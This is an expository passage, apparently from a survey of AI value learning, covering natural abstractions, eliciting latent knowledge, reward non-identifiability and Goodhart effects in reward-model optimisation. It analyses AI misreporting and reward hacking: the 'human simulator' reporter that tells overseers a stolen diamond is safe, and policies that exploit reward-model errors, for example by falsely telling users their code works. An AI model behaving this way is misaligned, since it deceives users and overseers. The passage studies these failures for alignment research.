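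Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so the theorems also allow for approximation. The redundancy condition then requires only that someone who has seen one part has little uncertainty left about Λ. To illustrate how the errors add up, Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asking each time whether most flips came up heads. The two answers nearly always agree. Someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the other, compared with one bit for someone who has seen nothing. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has on average at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

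Their standard physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas has nearly the same temperature, and apart from that the chunks are nearly independent.

Things that people value fit these conditions to different degrees. A genocide leaves graves, refugees and missing people in many places, so many separate pieces of evidence could reveal it even if a handful of pictures does not. A stranger's private happiness leaves far fewer traces. Helpfulness is probably somewhere in between. For example, one part of the evidence could be whether a program runs next month, and the other could be what the programmer wrote to the assistant today. A programmer may send thanks for a fix that fails a week later, so neither part settles whether the fix helped. The theorem then doesn't guarantee a translation between the network's concept of helpfulness and the programmer's,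 although the two might match anyway.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed an earlier form of the theory. They objected that its theorems mostly described infinite limits, although most interesting concepts matter only at ordinary distances. For example, the speed of a turning gear matters to someone a few feet away but not in another galaxy. They also noted that several claims had only sketches of proofs. The 2025 paper largely answers both objections because it proves its theorems for just two parts of the world and tracks the errors.

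Another of their objections still applies. Information theory measures whether one variable determines another but doesn't account for how much work it takes to compute the answer. A well-encrypted message determines the original text, but nobody without the key can recover it in practice. Alice's concept could likewise be a function of Bob's that no one could ever compute. Designers would then have the same problem as with the simulation of molecules, which contains the information they want in a form they can't use. Wentworth and Lorell promise translation only "in principle" and leave the people or systems involved to match words to variables.

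Chan, Lang and Jenner also showed that the results depend on how someone divides up the world. They imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line. The particles' positions share information, because either one reveals the side. A physicist could equally well describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the displacement between them, and these two quantities don't share that information, because the displacement reveals nothing about the side. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide up the world in the same way, which is a strong assumption when one is a person and the other is a neural network.

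No theorem shows that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that contains all the information one part of the world provides about another, so using it would help a system with limited capacity. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that people should rely mostly on other evidence to decide whether minds share concepts, and that experiments might be the best way to get it.

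### Alien concepts and the evidence from networks

*Abstractions are not Natural* summarises the natural abstraction hypothesis, which it disputes, as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same compact summaries of the world. Sceptics think a very capable system might instead have concepts that people would find alien. Their extreme case is a system that predicts everything by simulating quantum fields and has no concept of a person. Both sides accept that no foreseeable computer could do this. However, a system with much more capacity than a human brain might still have less need for the summaries that people rely on.

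Sceptics argue that alien concepts could do harm even in a system that can predict which outcomes people would accept, because this ability only helps while there is a person whose answer it can predict. When nobody is there to judge a situation, the system has to fall back on whatever it learned to track during training. That might be the person's opinions, or something that only coincided with them, such as the pattern of sound waves in the room where the person spoke. Defenders answer that this is the familiar problem of whether a system copes with new situations, and that a system with ordinary concepts can have it too.

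Experiments can test whether separately trained neural networks come to organise information in the same way, which is at least part of the dispute. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence up to 2023 mixed. Different image-recognition networks often learned similar internal features, and researchers had found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a system that taught itself the game. But McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that training the same language model several times produced versions that behaved differently on new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task.

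Huh and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates it with a picture of images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying world. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained only on photographs and a model trained only on text should come to represent the same things as similar to one another.

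To test this, researchers give a vision model a set of images and a language model the matching captions. For one measure, they find each image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and count how many of those neighbours' captions are also close to the original image's caption in the language model. For other measures, they compare the whole pattern of similarities. Scores on both kinds of measure were higher for more capable language models.

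However, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can raise similarity scores. Larger models describe each item with more numbers, which makes even unrelated models look similar on measures that compare everything at once. They also have more layers, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, larger models are more likely to match well by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, then counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

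Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models better on which items were close to each other, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

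Later work questioned the conclusion that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models also converge on relations that span the whole set of items, and that the similarity weakens as the test requires a closer match in exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the drop in overall similarity may come from how the correction handles the best match among layers, which leaves the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Together, these papers are strong evidence that capable networks share much of their structure, though it seems to consist more of relations between things than of exact measurements.

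This somewhat supports Wentworth's argument about trees, but supports the argument about values much less. The tests measure whether models group pictures and captions alike, not whether they agree on which outcomes are better. Two reward models could both group the polished page with other polished pages, yet one could score them all high and the other score them all low. The networks also learned mostly from photographs that people took and sentences that people wrote, so they may share human concepts because of what people chose to record. That would be reassuring about language models, but less so about a system that learned mainly from its own experience. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have barely begun to study convergence in models that predict the results of actions, which are closer to what a system that acts on values would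 need.

### Reporting the facts or predicting what people would say

Even if a network contains the right concept, training it to answer questions using its internal knowledge could instead teach it to give the answers that people would give. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond.

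A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and choose the actions that seem to keep a diamond safe. Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room.

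The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases people can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the footage. People are always right in the training cases, so both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training penalty. But if the diamond is gone and a plan has fooled the people watching,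 the direct translator reports that it is gone while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

If people make consistent mistakes in the training data, the human simulator has an advantage, because it has learned how they think and can copy those mistakes. The coding assistant's raters make this kind of mistake when they assume that a polished page means the fix works. Wentworth's hope that noisy data would stop a system from modelling its raters applies to random mistakes, which neither reporter can predict.

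Christiano and colleagues then tried to find training data that would separate the two reporters. They imagined having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. The camera's software might have a hundred flaws, and the operator might exploit one that the observers didn't think to check. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get the answer wrong, but one that imitated an extremely careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right. That reporter could still miss a trick that no human would understand, such as one based on unknown physics in the camera's transistors.

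AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them more science. However, training may find useful knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow, in which case the predictor would still contain knowledge that people lack. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might have no variable for "diamond". The report calls this an ontology mismatch, and it is essentially the same as Wentworth's pointers problem.

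Another approach is to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters fit the data. This is easier if direct translation is simple. If "the diamond is in the room" is a natural abstraction, the predictor may already have a variable for it that the reporter only needs to read. If the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them could take more computation than imitating a person. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict from the footage alone. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, it can earn this reward by using the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

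The Alignment Research Center wanted methods that work in the worst case, so it counted a method as failing if there was any plausible way for it to go wrong. Christiano and colleagues said it wasn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they did not claim it would usually be a human simulator. They also limited themselves to plain questions of fact. A reporter that gave truthful answers about whether the program still crashes would help the coding assistant's designers a great deal, since raters could then stop rewarding polished pages that fix nothing. Its answers would not settle whether an assistant should refuse a dangerous request, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

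## What preference data leaves undetermined

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every training case, so no amount of training on such cases can distinguish them. Preference data has a similar limit. Researchers have proved that some differences in what people value do not affect their choices, so developers cannot detect these differences by collecting more choices. Some of them are harmless, but others change what a trained system does.

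### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards for which a given way of behaving is the best possible. Suppose every situation s has a reward R(s), and let V(s) be the total reward a person can expect from s onwards if they keep behaving as they do. Rewards further in the future count for slightly less. As Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the behaviour is optimal when, in every situation, the chosen action leads to at least as much expected value as any other:

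Σ P(s′ | s, chosen action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, other action) V(s′)

If we assume that a person chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, watching them rules out any reward function under which another action would have been better. But it can't rule out a reward that is the same in every situation, because every action then has the same expected total. Anything the person does is therefore consistent with their caring about nothing.

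Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of maximum-margin methods, which seek a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule excludes the constant reward, but it comes from the algorithm's designers, not the behaviour.

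Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward, even in unlimited amounts, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If two rewards would produce exactly the same data, no method can use that data to tell them apart. This matters only if the two rewards would lead to different results when used.

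One harmless difference is potential shaping, which gives each situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. For example, an assistant might get extra points for finding a bug and lose them when it moves on. Over a whole course of action, these additions cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting point. Every course of action from that point gains or loses the same amount, so the same one remains best.

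Other differences between rewards are harmless only while actions keep the same consequences. Suppose an edit to a program fixes a bug permanently half the time, and the other half the fix later breaks. One reward gives 1 point for either result. Another gives 102 points for the lasting fix and −100 for the one that breaks. Both average 1 point, so a person who chooses by average reward would behave the same way under either. But if the programming language changes and 90% of these fixes now break, the edit still averages 1 point under the first reward and averages −79.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when data has this ambiguity, a reward that fits it perfectly can give any average value to actions whose consequences have changed. Their result requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

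Comparisons can reveal more than behaviour does, partly because raters make mistakes. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and choose the better of two options 73% of the time, the options differ in reward by 1 point. Enough comparisons between fragments of behaviour then determine the reward for every step that could occur.

Raters who never made mistakes would reveal only which option was better. They would rank three outcomes the same way whether the outcomes were worth 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. But a gamble with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes is worth 5 on average, which is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in an unchanged environment, but error-free comparisons are not.

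A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to one another because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between them, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is good. The answer may only be better than other bad answers to the same prompt.

### Telling values from mistakes

These results assume that researchers know how people turn their values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation still can't see the reward or the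 planner.

Suppose a programmer with a deadline keeps accepting polished suggestions that don't work. Most people would say that she values working code and sometimes misjudges it. But other explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

| Explanation | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Working code | Tries to get it, but makes mistakes |
| Fully rational | 1 point for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the best action |
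| Fully anti-rational | −1 point for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the worst action |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts as she does regardless of reward |

Observing her for longer can't show which of the four explanations is right, because they all predict everything she would do. Any reward is consistent with her behaviour, since her planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward is.

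When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. With one more instruction that applies the planner to the reward, any such program will also produce the programmer's behaviour. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces her behaviour.

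The fully rational explanation needs only that description and a short instruction to give 1 point for each action it describes. The anti-rational and indifferent explanations are about as easy to construct. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length, so a preference for simplicity can't rule them out.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish the sensible explanation from its opposite. We can reverse everything the programmer values, then have the planner reverse it again before using it. In this version, she wants to avoid working code but is very bad at doing so. It predicts the same behaviour as the sensible explanation and is only a few instructions longer.

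These proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, as in most ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include how strong each bias is. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so some of the information in a sensible explanation comes from whoever is judging. The result about reversed values holds even if this argument is wrong.

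Asking the programmer whether she regrets accepting the broken code doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that gets everything backwards could produce it too. If she says she regrets it, we would normally believe that it was a mistake, because we already assume that people's regrets tend to reflect what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, and argue that people must share many of them, because they often agree about one another's mistakes. A system can use the same assumptions, but it has to get them from something other than the behaviour it is trying to explain.

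### Pooling raters who want different things

Preference data usually comes from many people, which creates another ambiguity even if none of them makes mistakes. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Each rater chooses the answer they value more. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model fits the data best when it scores A higher by

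ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The model ranks A above B even though the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 and the average value of B is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

A better algorithm wouldn't solve this problem. If the 40% valued B at 1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but B's average value would fall to 0.4 and A would be the better answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

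They give the example of an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most students but could be very costly for those who need the money.

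Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when there are more than two answers and raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average win rate against the others, and it can produce a different winner from majority rule. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 49% prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the others 51% of the time. B loses narrowly to A but always beats C, so it wins 74.5% of its comparisons and gets the highest score. B would still score highest if the 51% cared so much about A that A had the highest average value.

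The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If they never ask anyone to compare B with C, A gets the highest score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no set of scores fits the choices exactly, training fits them as closely as possible, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. Raters who understand this can also try to change the result by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 51% could put A first by claiming to prefer C to B.

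Pooled scores match the average values when raters' departures from the average are random in the same way for every answer. Careless clicking may roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant case does not, because raters disagree mostly about one kind of answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the pooled reward to a hidden social welfare function, an unstated rule for combining different people's interests. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because removing the separate reward model doesn't decide whose preferences count.

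### Close calls and missed differences

A 60–40 split doesn't even show that the raters disagree. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who would all make the same judgment if they had time to think, but who often miss things:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. For a 60–40 split, it is about 0.41. The default covers habits such as choosing the longer answer. If there is no default and attention is 1, A is better by 0.41. If there is no default and attention is 0.1, A is better by 4.1. The answers could also be equally good, and a default of 0.41 could account for the whole split. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't generally separate these explanations.

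The coding assistant's raters might split evenly between a working fix and a broken one because the difference doesn't matter to them, or because they didn't run the code. A standard reward model gives the two answers the same score in either case. Xing points out that serious problems with an AI system's answers may well be ones that raters miss, since a misleading answer can look as good as a correct one.

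The ranking can also be wrong when raters pay more attention to some pairs than to others. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. If raters easily notice that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than C, the scores can put B above A, even though most raters choose the better answer in every pair.

Xing found a sign of such inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. If each model had a single score, model A's lead over model B plus B's lead over model C would equal A's lead over C. The votes departed from this rule by more than chance would explain. The cause could be uneven attention or voters wanting different things, and the votes alone may not show which.

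Some gaps in a reward model's concept of helpfulness come from a lack of data. If its training data includes few questions about databases, developers can collect more comparisons on that topic. More data of the same kind won't fill other gaps. If raters never run the code they're judging, more of their comparisons will only show more precisely how people judge code they haven't run. A reward model can therefore fit its data perfectly and still have a partial concept of helpfulness. To fill this second kind of gap, developers have to add an assumption or change the kind of data they collect.

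### Better assumptions and richer feedback

The most common assumption is that people usually choose what they value and make random mistakes. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, but it can lead to wrong conclusions when people repeat a mistake. For example, someone who always forgets to back up their files will look like someone who doesn't mind losing them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe methods that instead model particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer these along with the person's values. They hoped that a few simple assumptions would be enough for a system to learn the rest from data.

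Assumptions about how people judge behaviour can affect how much researchers learn from preference data. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), comparisons identify rewards better if people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available than if they add up the rewards it earned. But researchers who make the wrong assumption may get a precise but incorrect answer.

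Another option is to tell the system which values to learn. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave their system a list of values and had it learn what each one meant and how much weight different people gave it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and drivers. The drivers were harder to learn about because their values were correlated. If the safest road is usually also the fastest, for instance, a driver's choices reveal little about whether they care more about safety or speed. Observing the same driver where the safest road isn't the fastest would help, and Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments.

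Developers can also collect more than a choice between two answers, such as how long the person took to choose. Xing examined a dataset of visual comparisons and found that response times contained information about the size of the difference that individual choices did not. In preference data, response times might help separate close calls from differences people missed, though judging a long answer involves much more than a visual comparison.

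Some reward models are designed to detect disagreement from ordinary comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each answer a range of possible scores. They used Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not label which criterion each rater had used. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from an assistant. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their ranges. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

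This is evidence that comparisons contain some information about hidden context, but the ranges don't reveal how strongly people feel in any absolute sense. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves, for a similar model, that multiplying every average score and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The paper proposes adding information about whether individual answers pass two fixed thresholds, which developers might collect by asking raters whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is excellent. These ratings can determine both the average and the spread if the model's other assumptions hold. Using them to compare how much different people care also requires assuming that those people mean the same thing by "excellent".

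### Predicting values from other values

Even if a system interpreted every choice correctly, those choices would reveal only a small part of what people value. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had a chance to show this by running from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from limited evidence the value generalisation problem. The problem grows more serious as systems become more capable, because they can bring about more situations that nobody has faced.

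De Font-Reaulx thinks that the problem is easier than it looks. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. He can infer this because the cousin presumably values his health. More generally, people value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to, so a system could predict these values from a smaller number of basic ones. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

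V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much they expect o to improve their prospects with respect to another outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0. She believes that a vaccine would reduce her chance of catching it from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 3 to 1, so the vaccine is worth 2 to her, even if she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake.

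A reward that records only the 2 points can't predict what Miriam would think of a different vaccine or a new disease. A system that also represents her reason could make a reasonable guess. De Font-Reaulx argues that a system could use the same kind of reasoning to predict that people don't want an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy so much else that they value.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* tested simple learning systems on people's judgments of actions described in text, covering ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. The systems did better at learning these judgments safely when they represented the actions more as humans do. This gives some support to the idea that structure can make up for limited data, but the experiments didn't test whether systems can infer one value from another.

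De Font-Reaulx's argument is most convincing for things people value as a means to something else. It is less helpful for basic values, which a system can't derive from anything deeper. Two people might have the same attitudes to scorpions and flu but disagree about whether privacy matters when losing it does no further harm. The method also needs to get the known values right. Miriam might have been vaccinated only because her employer required it, and a system that missed this could draw many wrong conclusions from one choice. So the method still depends on assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values and beliefs.

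De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when someone's values depend on a false belief. For example, a person may want to smoke only because they think it has little effect on their health. Even if a system accurately represented both what this person wants and what they would want if they knew the risks, its designers would still have to decide which it should act on.

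## What happens when an approximate value function is optimised

Because preference data leaves so much undetermined, any reward model will be wrong about some answers. The effect of these errors depends on their nature and on how strongly developers optimise for the score. Someone who uses a slightly inaccurate score to choose between two answers will usually choose well. But training a policy at length to maximise the same score can make the policy worse than it was at the start.

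The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It comes from a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The law is too crude to apply directly to reward models, because some inaccurate measures remain good targets under any amount of optimisation.

### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose that the score a reward model gives an answer is the answer's real value plus an error:

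proxy score = value + error

Suppose also that the value and the error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If an answer scores u, how valuable should we expect it to be? The value and the error have the same distribution, so neither is more likely to be responsible for a high score. On average, each contributes half:

expected value at score u = u / 2

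Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a more general version in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The value's share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of the value's and the error's variances. If the value had a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 3, the share would be a quarter.

An answer that scores 4 is therefore worth only 2 on average, but it is still a better choice than an answer that scores 2. If a developer generates more answers and keeps the one with the highest score, its average value rises half as much as its average score. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average value of about 1.8. For 10,000 answers, these averages are about 5.4 and 2.7.

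This can change if the errors have heavy tails, where the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When an answer scores 10 and the errors are normal, the most likely explanation is that the value and the error are both about 5. When the errors are heavy-tailed, one enormous error can be much more likely than a fairly large value combined with a fairly large error, so the answer is probably ordinary. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The value is normal in both cases.

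| Proxy score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed errors, the most promising answers score a little above 3. Smaller errors would delay the fall but not prevent it.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises, so in the limit the developer gains nothing by selecting. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the value's, the proxy score and the value are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers.

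The usual penalty for diverging from the reference model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³ under the reference model. A policy could raise its average score by 10 by writing answers with errors of about 1,000 once in every 100 answers, at a divergence of about 0.15. Another policy could get the same increase from errors of about a million once in every 100,000 answers, at a divergence of only about 0.0003. The second policy scores much higher than the reference model with almost no penalty, although nearly all its answers are the same as before.

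Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most samples of scores looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring strings of text found nothing extreme. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, but it found no evidence that these models have the heavy-tailed problem.

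Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are also independent of the value, which they probably aren't. For example, raters can check a two-line fix more easily than a page of explanation, so the largest errors may occur mostly in the less useful answers. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of value. Answers with values between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors, and all other answers have none. A very high score is far more likely to belong to an ordinary answer with a large positive error than to an excellent answer, so stronger selection never raises the average value above 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes degrees of the Goodhart effect, from harmless to harmful.

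### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided these failures into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018):

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the example with normal errors.
- In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between the score and the value no longer holds.
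- In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the value, such as padding an answer because good answers tend to be long.
- In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

Several kinds of Goodhart failure can occur at once. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to deal with, because designers who know how large the errors tend to be can discount the scores to match. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate. The relationship between score and true value may hold for every answer a weak system produces and fail suddenly for a stronger system, so the designers have no earlier failures from which to estimate a discount.

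### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can do harm even if it contains no random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studied proxies that measure only some of the things people value.

Suppose that an assistant has ten units of effort to divide between two goods, and the proxy counts only the first. The first good might be how clear an answer looks, and the second how reliably the code runs. The proxy is highest when the first good gets all ten units. How bad this is depends on the formula for the true utility:

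| First good | Second good | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower bound |

If the true utility is the sum of square roots, the division that maximises the proxy scores 3.16, against a best possible 4.47. A designer might accept this 29% loss in exchange for a proxy that is easy to measure. If the true utility is the sum of logarithms, the loss grows without limit as the second good runs out. The proxy and the omission are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in whether people can do without the second good, which a designer cannot determine from the proxy.

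Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow any number of goods, as long as resources are limited and people always prefer more of each good. They prove that if optimising an incomplete proxy settles on a final state, every good the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. They also find the conditions under which this makes people arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns help meet the first condition, because each further unit of a measured good adds less while the omitted goods keep falling.

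In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy includes only two of these, total utility rises at first and later falls, whichever two the designers choose.

The argument depends on the goods competing for resources. A weak assistant may be able to make its answers clearer and its code more reliable at the same time, and a proxy that measured only clarity would then do little harm. Competition is more likely once the assistant has made the easy improvements. This is one reason a proxy might work well early in training and badly later.

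### Why a small average error can still be costly

Developers often test a reward model by measuring how well it predicts choices between answers that weren't in its training data. But they ultimately care about regret, the difference in true value between the best policy they could have trained and the one they got. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that several earlier evaluations had distinguished a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the policy trained with it.

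A reward model can be accurate on average and still produce high regret. Suppose that for some question the reference model writes a working fix 9,999 times in 10,000, and otherwise tells the user that the program is already fine. The fix is worth 1 and the reward model scores it 1. The other answer is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 11. The average error over the reference model's answers is 0.0011, and fewer than one comparison in 4,000 would include the bad answer.

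Under the earlier formula, in which β sets the strength of the divergence penalty, the best policy gives the bad answer 69% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.5. The test measured errors on answers that the reference model usually writes, but training then moved the policy to an answer that the reference model hardly ever writes.

Some kinds of accuracy limit regret. If the reward model's score is off by at most ε for every answer, the highest-scoring answer is worth at most 2ε less than the best one. At worst, the score is ε too high for the highest-scoring answer and ε too low for the best one. However, nobody can check every possible answer to confirm that the error stays within ε.

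A small average error is enough if the policy makes no answer much more likely than it was under the reference model. If no answer becomes more than k times as likely, the average size of the error becomes at most k times as large. In the example, a k of 10 would keep the average error at or below 0.011, but the policy with β at 1 made the bad answer nearly 7,000 times as likely.

Designers can't expect a guarantee that covers every policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews two earlier results that help explain why. Skalse, Howe and colleagues called a pair of rewards unhackable if increasing one never decreases the other, and found that, apart from trivial cases, both rewards must then rank all policies in the same order. An approximate reward will rarely match the intended reward's ranking this closely. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed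 that when rewards are learned from comparisons, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data covers the relevant answers well enough.

### Measuring over-optimisation

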